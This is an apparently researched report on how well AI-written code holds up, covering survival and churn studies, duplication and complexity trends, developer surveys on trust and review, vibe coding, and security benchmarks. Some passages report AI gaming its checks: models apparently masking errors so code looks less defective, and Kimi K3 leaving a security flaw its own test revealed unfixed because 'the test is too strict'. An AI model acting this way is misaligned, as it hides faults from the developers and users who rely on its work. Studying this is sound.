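After a project merges an agent's pull request, researchers track how much of the code people later rewrite, how much duplicates existing code, and how many defects it turns out to have. These measures are better indicators of code quality than the merge rate, but some can rise for good reasons as well as bad ones.

### One copied block, three measures

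The simplest measure is the survival rate:

survival rate = added lines that are still unchanged ÷ lines added

GitClear, a company that sells software for measuring programmers' work, counts a line as churn if someone reverts or updates it less than two weeks after it first appears. It counts code as duplicated when at least five meaningful lines in a row repeat. SonarQube, a code-checking program, usually looks for ten or more repeated statements, so it misses short copies that GitClear would count.

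Suppose an agent adds 40 lines to an online shop's phone app, including ten copied from the website's tax calculation. On day 4, a developer corrects the first three of the ten lines in the app but forgets to make the same correction on the website. On day 12, a colleague notices that the shop has two tax calculations, moves the correct one into a function that both the app and the website can use, and deletes the copied block.

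| | Day 3 | Day 7 | Day 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines unchanged | 40 | 37 | 30 |
| Survival rate | 100% | 92.5% | 75% |
| Copied lines remaining | 10 | 7 | 0 |

After two weeks, churn is 25%, mostly from the colleague's improvement. If she hadn't looked, churn would have been only 7.5%, but the website and the app would still be charging different amounts of tax.

High churn can mean that the code was poor or that the team improves its work quickly. Some teams merge a rough version on purpose and revise it once customers have tried it. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, used AI models to classify 5,303 later changes to merged code by purpose, then corrected the results using 618 changes that people had classified. Only about one in four changes fixed a defect, and the share was nearly the same for agents' code and people's code.

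### GitClear's trends

GitClear raised the alarm about churn in its first report, Harding (2024). Its newest edition, produced with the software company GitKraken, covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) gives these results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Duplicated code | 81% more |
| Moved code, a sign that people are reorganising code to reuse it | 70% less |
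| Changes to code that nobody had touched for over a year | 74% less |
| Calls to other functions in new code | 35% less |
| Error masking | 47% more |

Error masking means catching an error without dealing with its cause. If a shop's tax service doesn't respond, for example, the program might charge no tax and carry on. Bill Harding, who runs GitClear, thinks AI models do this because code that never crashes is less likely to be labelled defective. Maintainers then have to work out which of these safeguards serve a purpose. Churn rose "only somewhat", which Harding found encouraging.

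Copied code matters because someone who fixes one copy can miss the others. LeadDev noted in its coverage of an earlier edition that academic research has repeatedly associated higher defect rates with copies that have to change together.

How far AI caused these trends is much less clear. The trends come from comparing all code in one year with all code in another, not AI-written lines with human-written ones. Anything else that changed over the same years, such as the mix of companies in the data, could have contributed. For an earlier edition, GitClear took each year's level of AI use from developer surveys, according to its slides in LeadDev's *Three Themes of AI Code Sabotage* (2025).

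The newest edition counts a quarter of commits as AI-assisted, which is too few to explain the whole decline in moved code. If those commits were the same size as the others and moved no code, and the rest moved as much as before, moved code would have fallen by 25%, but it fell by 70%. So either AI wrote far more than a quarter of the code, or people also changed how they work.

Some of the declines could also come from the growth in new code. If GitClear measures work on old code as a share of all changes, a team that does the same amount of this work but triples its total output will show a two-thirds decline. That wouldn't mean the team was neglecting its old code more than before, though the team will have more old code to maintain in a few years.

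GitClear benefits when managers worry about the problems its software measures, but it has published results that complicate its warnings. Its *AI Research Background* summarises a January 2026 study in which heavy AI users produced nine times as much churn as non-users, but also four to ten times as much durable code. Their churn relative to durable code was therefore roughly 0.9 to 2.25 times that of non-users. GitClear attributes the productivity gap partly to the kind of developer who uses AI most.

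### Does agents' code last?

*Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,560 commits from each of five agents with 1,560 commits by people, all from merged pull requests. People's commits were more likely to survive completely after three days, one week and three weeks. Agents' commits had more churn and slightly more deletions.

The differences in survival were small. Popescu and colleagues measured them with Cliff's delta:

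δ = P(the agent's commit survives better) − P(the human's commit survives better)

Each probability is for a randomly chosen pair of commits, one from an agent and one from a person. The results ranged from −0.05 to −0.14, where −1 would mean that the person's commit always survived better.

Pull request size may explain part of the gap. The median pull request changed 376 lines for Claude Code and about 60 for people, and a larger change is less likely to survive unedited. If each line had an independent 1% chance of being edited, 55% of 60-line changes would survive unedited, but only 2% of 376-line changes would. Real edits tend to affect neighbouring lines together, so the true effect of size is much weaker.

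Popescu and colleagues also counted churn from the agent's first commit, before any review, to avoid mixing in people's edits. Corrections that a reviewer requested before the merge may therefore count as churn, which would make a well-reviewed change look unstable.

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 648,959 lines from 2,794 pull requests in 215 projects, from the merge until the end of 2025. Within two weeks of merging, people had changed or deleted 9.6% of human-written lines, 12.0% of Devin's and 8.3% of those from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code. Over the whole period, agents' lines were 17% less likely to change at any given moment than human-written lines in the same project.

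That 17% depends on counting every pull request equally. Rahman and colleagues show why the weighting matters with an imaginary project that has 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody touches. The share of code that changed is 91% if every line counts equally, but only 1% if every pull request does. When they counted every line equally in the real data, the difference between agents and people was no longer statistically clear.

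In their November paper, Rahman and colleagues analysed the same data in 88 ways. For the four agents other than Devin, the code lasted longer than people's in 24 of 44 analyses and less long in one. Most of that advantage came from Copilot. Devin's code seemed to change sooner in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects when each line counted as independent evidence, but only three of those results remained after allowing for lines in the same project often changing together. Comparisons within projects showed no difference for Devin, but only 31 projects had both kinds of code, so the analysis could have missed a difference smaller than threefold.

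This is fairly good evidence against the idea that teams merge agents' code and soon throw it away. The evidence on defects is less reassuring. Rahman and colleagues cite Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' study of 218 projects, in which agents' pull requests had 1.62 times the odds of needing a fix within 30 days. If 10% of people's pull requests needed one, about 15% of agents' would. They also cite Xia and Miller, who found that agents' code changed about as often as people's but needed defect fixes 1.49 times as often. When Rahman and colleagues repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data, the result depended on how they decided which changes were fixes.

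### What happened after projects adopted Cursor

More code can make a project harder to maintain, even if each line is as good as before. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied this by using difference-in-differences to compare 806 GitHub projects that had added a configuration file for Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't. Most of the 806 added the file between August 2024 and March 2025.

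| Outcome | Average change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Commits per month | 3% more, possibly chance |
| Lines added per month | 29% more |
| Warnings from a code checker | 30% more |
| Complexity | 42% more |
| Share of duplicated lines | 7% more, possibly chance |

The warnings flag possible bugs, security holes and code that is hard to maintain. The complexity score rises when code is harder to follow, for example when it has conditions inside other conditions.

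Commits to the projects rose by 55% in the first month and 14% in the second, with no clear gain after that, but the extra warnings and complexity remained.

Most of the increase in warnings seems to come from there being more code. After allowing for each project's size, He and colleagues found that Cursor had no clear effect on warnings but still raised complexity by about 9%. This rise in complexity is the better evidence that the AI wrote worse code than people would have, although complexity scores were designed with human readers in mind.

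He et al. also found that added complexity slows later work. But complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel out Cursor's initial boost, so they suspect that many developers became frustrated and stopped using it. A configuration file shows only that someone in the project tried Cursor. The median project also had only three contributors, so these results may not hold for companies that require code review.

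### Giving the code to another developer

Warnings and complexity scores measure only indirectly how hard code is to maintain. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) measured this more directly by asking developers to extend code that someone else had written. The experiment had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers.

In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, 75 new participants each received one of these solutions at random and had to extend it without AI. They took about as long whether or not the first developer had used AI. The finished code also had similar quality scores, and test coverage and how productive people felt didn't differ significantly. Code from habitual AI users led to slightly higher quality scores, but this result was uncertain.

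The experiment was too small to rule out a modest penalty. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.66 standard deviations, but only a 17% chance of detecting one of 0.2. If completion times had a standard deviation of an hour, the experiment would probably have detected a delay of 40 minutes but missed one of 12 minutes.

The study randomized who received which code, but not who used AI in the first phase. The participants who used AI already liked working with it, so their code may have differed for reasons other than the AI. Borg and colleagues adjusted for Java skill, which removes only part of this problem.

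The task was also an easy test of AI-assisted code. The application was small, some participants called the work too simple, and every solution had to pass acceptance tests before another developer received it. The experiment took place in late 2024, when participants mostly used Copilot and ChatGPT and nobody gave the whole task to an autonomous agent. A developer who had written part of the code with AI probably still understood it, which is less certain when an agent returns a finished pull request. The result is good evidence that using AI doesn't inevitably make code hard to maintain, but it doesn't show what happens after a year of large changes that nobody has read closely.

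### Security flaws and their denominators

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, ran automatic code checkers before and after 302,600 commits marked with an AI tool's name. Depending on the tool, 7.5% to 14.8% of commits introduced at least one issue. Of these issues, 89.3% were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it, and the rest were errors and security problems. Of the issues they tracked, 22.7% were still in the projects' latest versions. These rates cover only AI-written commits, so they don't show whether people would have done better.

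The Software Improvement Group, which sells code analysis, reports in *State of Software 2026* (2026) that AI-generated code has twice as many security violations as human-written code. But the figure comes from an experiment with only 16 generated projects, which the company acknowledges may not be representative.

The best count of AI-linked flaws in released software comes from Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, which looks for signs of AI in the code behind publicly reported vulnerabilities. Between May 2025 and March 24, 2026, it scanned 46,831 security advisories and linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI-generated code, or about one per 600 advisories. Only 24% of the advisories came with a fix, and without one it is hard to trace a flaw to the change that introduced it. Among advisories with a fix, the rate would be about one in 144.

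Neither figure measures how often AI writes vulnerable code, which would require knowing how much of the code was AI-written. The count also misses any AI code that left no trace. Hanqing Zhao of the Georgia Tech lab told The Register, for *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, that the true number was probably five to ten times higher. His example was OpenClaw, which appears to be heavily vibe-coded. It had more than 300 advisories, but the lab could confidently link only about 20 of them to AI. If Zhao is right, AI-generated code contributed to between 0.8% and 1.7% of all advisories.

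The monthly count rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to InfoSecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. AI was writing more code over this period, and more of that code may have been labelled as AI-generated. The code may also have been getting worse. Three months of data are too few to tell these explanations apart.

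Data on production incidents are even scarcer. Google's 2024 DORA report linked each 25% increase in AI use to 7.2% more instability, according to LeadDev, but this is only a correlation, and it dates from before most teams used agents.

### Is weak review to blame?

Every fault in merged code is one that an author made and every check missed. Suppose users of two teams' software encounter five faults per 100 changes. The first team's drafts might have contained ten faults, of which reviewers caught half, and the second team's 20, of which reviewers caught three-quarters. The second team has better reviewers and worse drafts, but both teams have the same fault rate after the merge.

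Most studies of merged code lack the "before" figure, so they can't separate the two causes, though a few results favour one over the other. *Echoes of AI* found no clear penalty for AI assistance in code that went to the next developer without peer review. This suggests that AI-assisted drafts of small features can be sound when the author is competent and the tests are good. In the Cursor study, the extra complexity in projects of the same size points to the drafts as the cause, though a strict reviewer could have sent some of that code back.

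In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, from Intel's librealsense project, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant, so the program failed when it reached that line. The mistake stayed in the code for over three weeks, even though common code checkers detect undefined names automatically. Duplicated code is harder to catch in review because the diff shows the new block but not the older one it repeats.

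*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) studied agents' "silent" pull requests, which received no comments, and found that 98.53% of them left the number of vulnerabilities in the project unchanged. A pull request's effect on security made no difference to whether the project accepted it. The people deciding on these changes therefore don't seem to have been filtering out the dangerous ones, though there were few to filter out. The result can't show how many more they would have caught by reading carefully.

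Company data also don't show whether weaker review leads to more defects. Bug reports stayed about level at Chen and Stratton's firms, where reviewers had become more demanding, but the share of reverts also didn't rise at the customer-support software firm, where people reviewed less. Weak review probably let through some simple mistakes like the one in librealsense, but it's unclear whether it caused the rises in duplication, complexity and known vulnerabilities. Growth in the amount of code explains at least as much, especially for warnings in the Cursor study.

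## What developers say about use, trust and reviewing

Researchers mostly have to ask developers what they think of AI-written code and whether they read it in private. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has asked about AI in its annual survey since 2023. Its *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) summarized the results as rising use and falling trust. The rise in use is well supported, but the fall in trust happened in a single year, 2025, when Stack Overflow also changed who answered the question.

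### Use and trust since 2023

The share of survey respondents who used AI tools to develop software rose from 44% in 2023 (Stack Overflow, *Hype or not?*, 2023) to 62% in 2024 (Stack Overflow, *2024 Developer Survey*, 2024) and 79% in 2025 (Stack Overflow, *Developer Survey 2025*, 2025). It was 83% in 2026, according to a training company's summary (Ardan Labs, *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust*, 2026). Wright's *Developers* (2023) gives the share who distrusted AI in 2023.

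| Year | Responses | Use AI tools | Trust their accuracy | Distrust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 90,000 | 44% | 42% | 27% |
| 2024 | About 65,000 | 62% | 43% | 30% |
| 2025 | About 49,000 | 79% | 33% | 46% |
| 2026 | About 31,000 | 83% | Different question | Different question |

The latest rise in use is hard to interpret because the survey question changed. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that Stack Overflow used to ask about AI in the "development process" but in 2026 asked about AI at work, so someone who uses a chatbot only to write emails could now count as a user. The spread of agents is clearer. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 31% of respondents used them in 2025, compared with 59% in a smaller survey in April 2026.

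Stack Overflow recruits volunteers for the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, and the number of responses has fallen by about two-thirds since 2023. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 64% now visit the site less for simple questions. Developers who ask AI everything are probably the least likely to see the survey, so it may understate both use and trust.

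### Why people use tools they don't trust

A tool can be useful even if it is often wrong, as long as checking its work is quick. Suppose a developer needs 60 minutes to fix a bug by hand, or 15 minutes to have an agent try and then check the result herself. If the agent fails, she still has to fix the bug by hand. If it succeeds half the time, she spends an average of 15 + 0.5 × 60 = 45 minutes per bug, which saves her 15 minutes even though she is right to distrust the agent. She breaks even if it succeeds a quarter of the time. This assumes that her check catches every wrong answer.

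The answers from 2026 fit this explanation. In its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), Stack Overflow replaced its question about accuracy with one about when people trust AI's output. The largest group, 48%, trusted it when they could easily verify it. Another 16% trusted it only for low-risk tasks, and 16% for many tasks but not for important decisions. Only 7% trusted it for important decisions too, while 12% didn't trust it for most tasks.

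Stack Overflow adds up the first four groups and reports that 87% had some trust in AI, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The two figures aren't comparable, because someone who trusts AI's output only after checking it could easily have answered "somewhat distrust" in 2025.

People can also keep using AI while they grow more annoyed with it. In 2025, 66% of respondents complained of AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45% said that debugging AI-generated code took more time. Only 16% said it was hard to understand how or why the code worked. These percentages include people who rarely use AI, so the complaints are probably more common among regular users. Almost-right answers also take the most work to check. In 2024, Stack Overflow asked about obstacles for whole teams instead. The most common were distrust of the output (66%) and the tools' lack of knowledge about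 the team's code (63%).

### Did trust really fall?

In 2024, 37,302 people answered the question about accuracy, almost exactly the number who said they used AI. In 2025, 33,244 people answered it, but only about 26,400 respondents used AI. So roughly 6,800 of the answers, or a fifth, came from people who didn't use AI, many of whom probably avoid it because they don't trust it.

This could explain most of the fall. If all 6,800 non-users distrusted AI, 41% of users trusted it and 32% distrusted it, compared with 43% and 30% the year before. Some non-users must have been neutral or even trusting, so trust among users probably fell by more than two points, but by less than the published ten points.

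The same problem affects the share of developers who view AI tools favourably, which fell from 72% in 2024 to 60% in 2025. In 2024 Stack Overflow seems to have asked only people who used AI or planned to, and in 2025 it asked nearly everyone. If none of the 2025 respondents who had ruled out using AI viewed it favourably, the figure for the rest would be 71%. Stack Overflow attributes the decline to novelty wearing off, and suggests that a new neutral option also affected some answers about trust. But the 2024 survey already had a neutral option, which 27% chose.

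A third question helps separate users from non-users, because in 2025 it included an option for people who don't use AI for complex tasks. Excluding those respondents, 36% said AI handled complex tasks well, the same as in 2024. The share who said it handled them badly rose from 43% to 48%. This suggests that opinion worsened slightly, and much less than the headline figures imply.

Google's DORA programme, which also surveys technology workers every year, found the opposite trend. The share of respondents with little or no trust in AI-generated code fell from 39% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, while the share using AI at work rose to 90%.

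The heaviest users of AI seem to be the least sceptical of it. In 2026, 71% of daily users viewed AI favourably, compared with 62% of all respondents. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 38% of daily users and 47% of weekly users named lack of trust as a barrier to learning with AI. This suggests that experience with AI doesn't make people distrust it, but disappointed users may have cut back, which would leave the satisfied ones among the daily users. To find out, Stack Overflow would need to survey the same people every year.

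### What reviewers notice

Reviewers can describe what happens when a colleague's pull request arrives more precisely than they can answer vague questions about trust in "AI tools". The best survey on this is by Newman and colleagues, who first interviewed 24 developers, most of them among the busiest reviewers at their company. This was apparently Microsoft, where Newman was an intern and the other three researchers work. They then emailed 28,130 people chosen at random from those who had recently commented on code there. About 9% responded and 6% finished the survey.

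With so few responses, who chose to answer could have skewed the results. People fed up with reviewing had more reason to take part, but the most overloaded had the least time. The comparisons with the past also rely on memory, and each comes from only about 240 to 320 people who had reviewed code before AI-assisted coding.

| What reviewers encountered | More often than before AI | Less often | At least half the time now |
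|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% | 47% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% | 24% |
| Their own review was less thorough than they wanted | 47% | 19% | 35% |
| They felt pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% | 41% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% | 27% |
| Evidence of adequate testing was missing | 34% | 34% | 40% |
| The code ignored the project's conventions | 33% | 34% | 33% |
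| The same mistakes appeared in several changes | 24% | 32% | 23% |
| The description lacked necessary context | 20% | 47% | 33% |

Authors who can't explain their changes have become more common, but the last column shows that three-quarters of reviewers meet them only sometimes or never. Oversized changes are a growing problem, and reviewers meet them often.

Reviewers noticed no clear change in how well code follows the project's conventions. This is surprising because METR's maintainers often rejected AI-written patches for not following conventions. But those maintainers saw agents' first attempts, whereas developers at this company may have corrected the code before submitting it. Newman and colleagues also had few answers per question, so they could have missed a small change.

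Pull request descriptions have improved, probably because an AI tool will write one even when the author would once have left it blank. But 42% said they now spent extra time on poorly explained changes more often, and only 25% said less often. Several interviewees said this was because AI-written descriptions tend to leave out why the author made the change. For example, a reviewer can read a full page of description and still not know whether the shop meant to stop taxing gift cards.

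The interviewees also complained of developers who ignored review comments or repeated mistakes, while survey respondents said both had become less common. Newman and colleagues suggest that senior developers with heavy review loads meet these problems more often. Some interviewees also worked on very old code, which AI tools handle badly. Company-wide averages can therefore hide a problem among the few people who do most of the reviewing.

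More than half of respondents (56%) also said reviewing was more mentally draining than before, while 24% disagreed, and 53% said they had less patience and focus for it. Most (71%) said they now concentrate more on design and intent. That may be a good use of their time if tests and AI reviewers catch the smaller mistakes. But reviewers might also focus on design because they have no time to read the details, and they could then miss mistakes such as a line that taxes an order twice.

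### AI review and keeping up

Newman and colleagues found that the 82% of respondents who had used AI to do some of their reviewing reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the number of reviews than those who hadn't. None of the four measures of AI use was associated with less difficulty.

People with the most reviews have the most reason to try AI review, so this doesn't show that AI review is useless. One interviewee built his own reviewing agent after realising he could spend eight hours a day on reviews alone. Suppose one developer gets 10 pull requests a week and reads each for half an hour without AI, which takes five hours. Another gets 30, and AI cuts her time to 20 minutes each, which takes ten hours. AI has saved her five hours, but she still has a harder week than her colleague, so a survey would link AI review to difficulty.

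Among respondents, 78% said AI had made their reviews better and 4% said worse, while 68% said it had made them faster and 11% said slower. These answers are weak evidence about speed, since the developers in METR's 2025 trial felt faster with AI but worked more slowly. After relying on AI, 46% of respondents worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient.

In the survey, nearly everyone at the company had seen AI review comments, but most reviewers still found it harder to keep up than before. This counts against the claim that AI review has already solved the problem. The company could measure how much AI review helps by giving it to randomly chosen teams and comparing their waiting times and missed faults with those of other teams.

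### The remedies reviewers prefer

Newman and colleagues also asked which measures people had used or seen, apart from AI review, and which two had helped most.

| Measure | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain the intent behind the change | 36% | 26% |
| The team documents unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
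| Managers encourage or reward reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| Changes must be ready before anyone reviews them | 41% | 15% |
| The project blocks changes that are too large | 18% | 11% |
| The team assigns more people or hours to reviewing | 31% | 11% |
| Meetings or messages promote better review habits | 22% | 3% |

The two favourites both return work to the author. Reviewers like that, but it may also reduce the total effort of verification, because an author can recognise a pointless edit much faster than a colleague can. Reviewers seem to miss the author's own check most. One interviewee thought authors should have to review their own code carefully before "asking my time to review the code the robot wrote".

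The last column makes rare measures look worse than they are, because respondents could choose the most helpful measures only from those they had used or seen. Only 18% had seen a project block large changes, but around three-fifths of them put it among the two most helpful measures. Only about a third of those who had seen extra people or hours did the same for that measure. Blocking large changes also directly addresses the problem that has grown the most.

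These are opinions about what helps, and nobody measured whether the practices developers favoured led to fewer faults. A rule that authors must review their own work is also hard to enforce. One manager in the study asks everyone to run an AI reviewer before submitting and then runs it again himself to check that they did, but this doesn't show whether they read the code.

### Do developers read the code they distrust?

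In a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 82% said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. It would benefit from a finding that people can't keep up with manual review, so it had no obvious reason to inflate this figure.

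But developers can "manually review" code without fully understanding it. In the same survey, 58% said they understood the intent of AI-generated changes but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

Sonar also surveyed over 1,100 people. Its *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* reports that AI hasn't brought the massive productivity gains many expected and attributes this to a bottleneck in verification. That fits what Newman's respondents said about keeping up, but Sonar sells code-checking software, so it has an interest in finding such a bottleneck.

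Developers may check code less than these answers suggest. Company records from the customer-support software firm show that people there approved about half of all pull requests without comment. LeadDev's respondents could count such an approval as a manual review even if nobody read the code, so the 82% is weak evidence of how much code people read.

Developers who distrust an agent's code also don't necessarily read it. They can run it, ask for more tests or have another AI system check it. The 48% who trust AI's output when they can "easily verify" it didn't say how they verify it. To explain how people verify AI's answers, Stack Overflow reports that 93% consider it important for AI to cite its sources. Sources help when someone asks which version of a library contains a bug, but an agent can't cite a source to show that its new checkout code charges the right tax.

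Even people who want to read the code may not have the time. The clearest sign is that 35% of Newman's respondents said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted. The survey was anonymous, and few people would exaggerate such a failing in themselves. This doesn't mean they approved the code unread, since a conscientious reviewer may be dissatisfied with a review that a colleague would consider thorough.

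None of these surveys compared each person's answers with their behavior. GitHub matched survey answers with usage records when it studied Copilot in 2022, and a company could do the same for reviewing if its developers agreed. It could then see whether developers who distrust AI-written code spend longer on each changed line, and whether they find more of the faults researchers planted in it. Newman and colleagues drew their sample from a company's records of review comments, but they couldn't link the answers to those records because the survey was anonymous.

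## Vibe coding and other ways of shipping unread code

It is unclear from surveys how many developers read AI-written code before they approve it, but some say they don't. In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, named this way of working "vibe coding" in a post on X. He told an AI tool what he wanted, often by voice, always clicked "Accept All" and no longer read the diffs. When he got an error message, he pasted it back without comment, which usually fixed the problem. When it didn't, he worked around the bug or asked for random changes until it went away.

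### From weekend projects to products

Karpathy described the method as "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects", but others soon dropped this limit from the definition. By late March, Fortune (2025) described vibe coding as a way for people who can't program to create apps and websites. In a retrospective a year after the original post, reproduced in gu-log's *Vibe Coding Turns One* (2026), Karpathy called the post a throwaway tweet he had fired off without thinking. He said AI models had been so limited in early 2025 that people mostly used vibe coding for fun projects and demos, and he proposed "agentic engineering" as a name for professional work with agents.

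Within weeks of the term "vibe coding" being coined, the programmer Simon Willison objected that people were using it for all AI-assisted programming. *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* (Willison, 2025) defines it as building software with an AI model without reviewing the code. If a developer has read the code, tested it thoroughly and can explain it to someone else, Willison calls the work software development, even if a model wrote the code.

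Willison had published more than 80 vibe-coded experiments, and he wanted people without a computing degree to be able to automate tedious tasks. But he advised beginners to keep to projects where a bug couldn't cost anyone money or damage their reputation, and to be careful with passwords, private data and services that charge by use. He also recommended having someone more experienced look at anything other people might use.

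Researchers use the term more loosely than he does. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 266 publications. Under its minimum definition, a developer describes the software in ordinary language and a model writes and revises the code. Only a stricter definition requires leaving the code unread, so a "vibe coder" in a study may check everything. The evidence is also thin, since only 58 of the 146 publications directly about the practice were empirical studies or evaluations of tools. Most comparable sources reported quick productivity gains and later maintenance costs, but Siddeeq and colleagues rate the evidence for both as weak.

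### Who does it and how they check

*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who vibe code, a third of them non-developers, a third novices and a third professionals. About 45% of the professionals said they always checked AI-generated code before using it. The only respondents who said they never did were non-developers. Non-developers were also more likely than professionals to respond to an error by prompting again instead of debugging, and to give up because they couldn't understand the code.

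All three groups rated the quality of the code about equally, so the non-developers seem to know that it can be faulty but are less able to do anything about it. The differences between the groups were modest, accounting for only about 5% to 7% of the variation in those two habits. The groups didn't clearly differ in how often they ran code without checking it or asked the AI to find its own mistakes. The grouping was also a little uncertain, since 25 of the 96 participants who described their experience twice, four weeks apart, put themselves in a different group the second time.

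Experience level stopped predicting these habits once Fawzy and colleagues accounted for how much people vibe coded, how long they had done it and how much they still coded without it. People who did more coding without AI checked its code more often. Writing code may keep people able to check it. If so, professionals who hand all their coding to agents could gradually start checking like beginners. But people who enjoy working with code may simply do more coding without AI and more checking.

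Most non-developers who vibe code do so for hobbies or personal projects, where a fault does little harm, but 17% said they used it for production work, compared with 33% of professionals.

Observation suggests that many professionals did read the code in 2025. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 developers with at least three years' experience work with AI agents for 45 minutes each. Nine carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Another used the agent only for explanations and wrote the code himself. The remaining three were working on unfamiliar tasks, where they would have found the code hardest to judge, and didn't necessarily read it. Instead, they checked the program's output and monitored the agent's decisions, for example refusing to let it install extra software.

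The title is therefore stronger than the observations support, since three of the 12 developers who used the agent's code may not have read it. People also tend to be more careful when a researcher is watching. None of the 99 developers in the accompanying survey said agents were suitable for working completely autonomously, even though Huang and colleagues had recruited people interested in AI tools. But both parts of the study ended in October 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since.

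In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (2026) admits that he no longer reviews every line that agents write, even for production software. He compares this to working in a large company, where he would use another team's image-resizing service without reading its code unless something went wrong. But someone on that team has normally read the code and will answer for it. Willison partly acknowledges this difference when he writes that Claude Code has no professional reputation to lose. He worries that each time unread code turns out to be right, he becomes more likely to trust an agent at the wrong moment.

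### What people do instead of reading

Vibe coders mostly check a program by running it. Someone who asked an agent to fix an online shop that charges tax twice can buy a discounted item and look at the total. This catches faults visible in the cases they try, but not a security hole that lets a customer read someone else's order by changing the number in the web address.

Pasting error messages back to the agent helps only with faults that produce a message. Even then, the agent may mask the error instead of fixing it, and someone who doesn't read the code can't tell the difference. GitClear found that error masking has become more common.

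Many people also ask the AI whether its code is right. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), an earlier review by Fawzy and colleagues of 101 sources such as blogs and forums, found that people widely left the checks to the AI, skipped testing and trusted the code uncritically. But a model that has misunderstood the task may repeat the misunderstanding when it checks its code. For the *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), security experts examined 20 failed attempts by each of six models. They found that when Kimi K3's own tests revealed a security problem, the model sometimes left it unfixed on the grounds that "the test is too strict".

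A second model may catch mistakes the first one missed. In a study by Wu, Ge and colleagues, the best of six models wrote code that was both working and secure for 113 of 450 tasks, but at least one of the six did so for 198. The models therefore didn't all fail on the same tasks, though the study didn't test whether they would find each other's mistakes in a review.

Automated tests are a stronger substitute, and vibe-coded projects increasingly have them. Hora, Montandon and Petrillo (2026), in *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?*, examined 335 GitHub projects whose creators described them as vibe-coded. They found tests in 43% of the projects from 2025 and 57% of those from 2026, rising to 72% late in the year. Around 90% of popular GitHub projects have tests, but many of those are larger and have more users, so they would need tests more. Agents may be adding tests without being asked,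 which would raise the figures for vibe-coded projects even if users were no more careful than before.

The value of a test depends heavily on who wrote it, because a model that overlooks a danger in its code can also overlook it in its tests. In one task from the *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Kimi K3 had to rebuild a file-import feature. It wrote 33 checks of its own, found and fixed a bug with damaged files, and passed all 14 hidden tests of whether the feature worked. It then failed all four hidden security tests because its code read uploaded files with a default setting that lets a file make the program create any kind of object, which attackers can exploit. Its own checks had missed this danger.

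Agents do better when they can work against a thorough set of tests that someone else has written. Willison's *92 posts tagged "vibe-coding"* describes several HTML parsers (programs that interpret the code of web pages) that people built by having agents work against an existing public test suite. HTML is an unusually good case because its rules are public and detailed, but even there the tests covered only part of what matters. One parser, written in Swift, took more than four times as long to run as an established Rust parser.

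Willison now puts more weight on use than on tests, because in half an hour an agent can produce a project with a hundred commits, neat documentation and tests for every line. He would rather have a vibe-coded program that someone has used every day for two weeks. Daily use can expose faults that nobody thought to test for, but it won't show what an attacker could do.

### Code that works but isn't secure

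*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark that measures how often agents write code that works but has a security hole. Its 200 tasks come from holes that open-source projects have already fixed. For each task, Zhao and colleagues went back to the version before the fix, deleted the feature that contained the hole and asked an agent to write the feature again. One set of hidden tests checks whether the feature works, and another, taken from the original fix, checks whether the new code has the same hole.

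One task comes from Home Assistant, a program that controls devices in people's homes. According to *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026), the original code let anyone on the network read the program's error log without logging in. Someone who tried this feature would see the log appear as intended.

In the original study, the best agent used Claude 4 Sonnet. It wrote working code for 61% of the tasks, but its code was both working and secure for only 10.5%. Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools, has since tested newer models. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, reports these results from September:

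| Model | Code works | Code works and is secure | Share of working code with the hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.0 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 70% |
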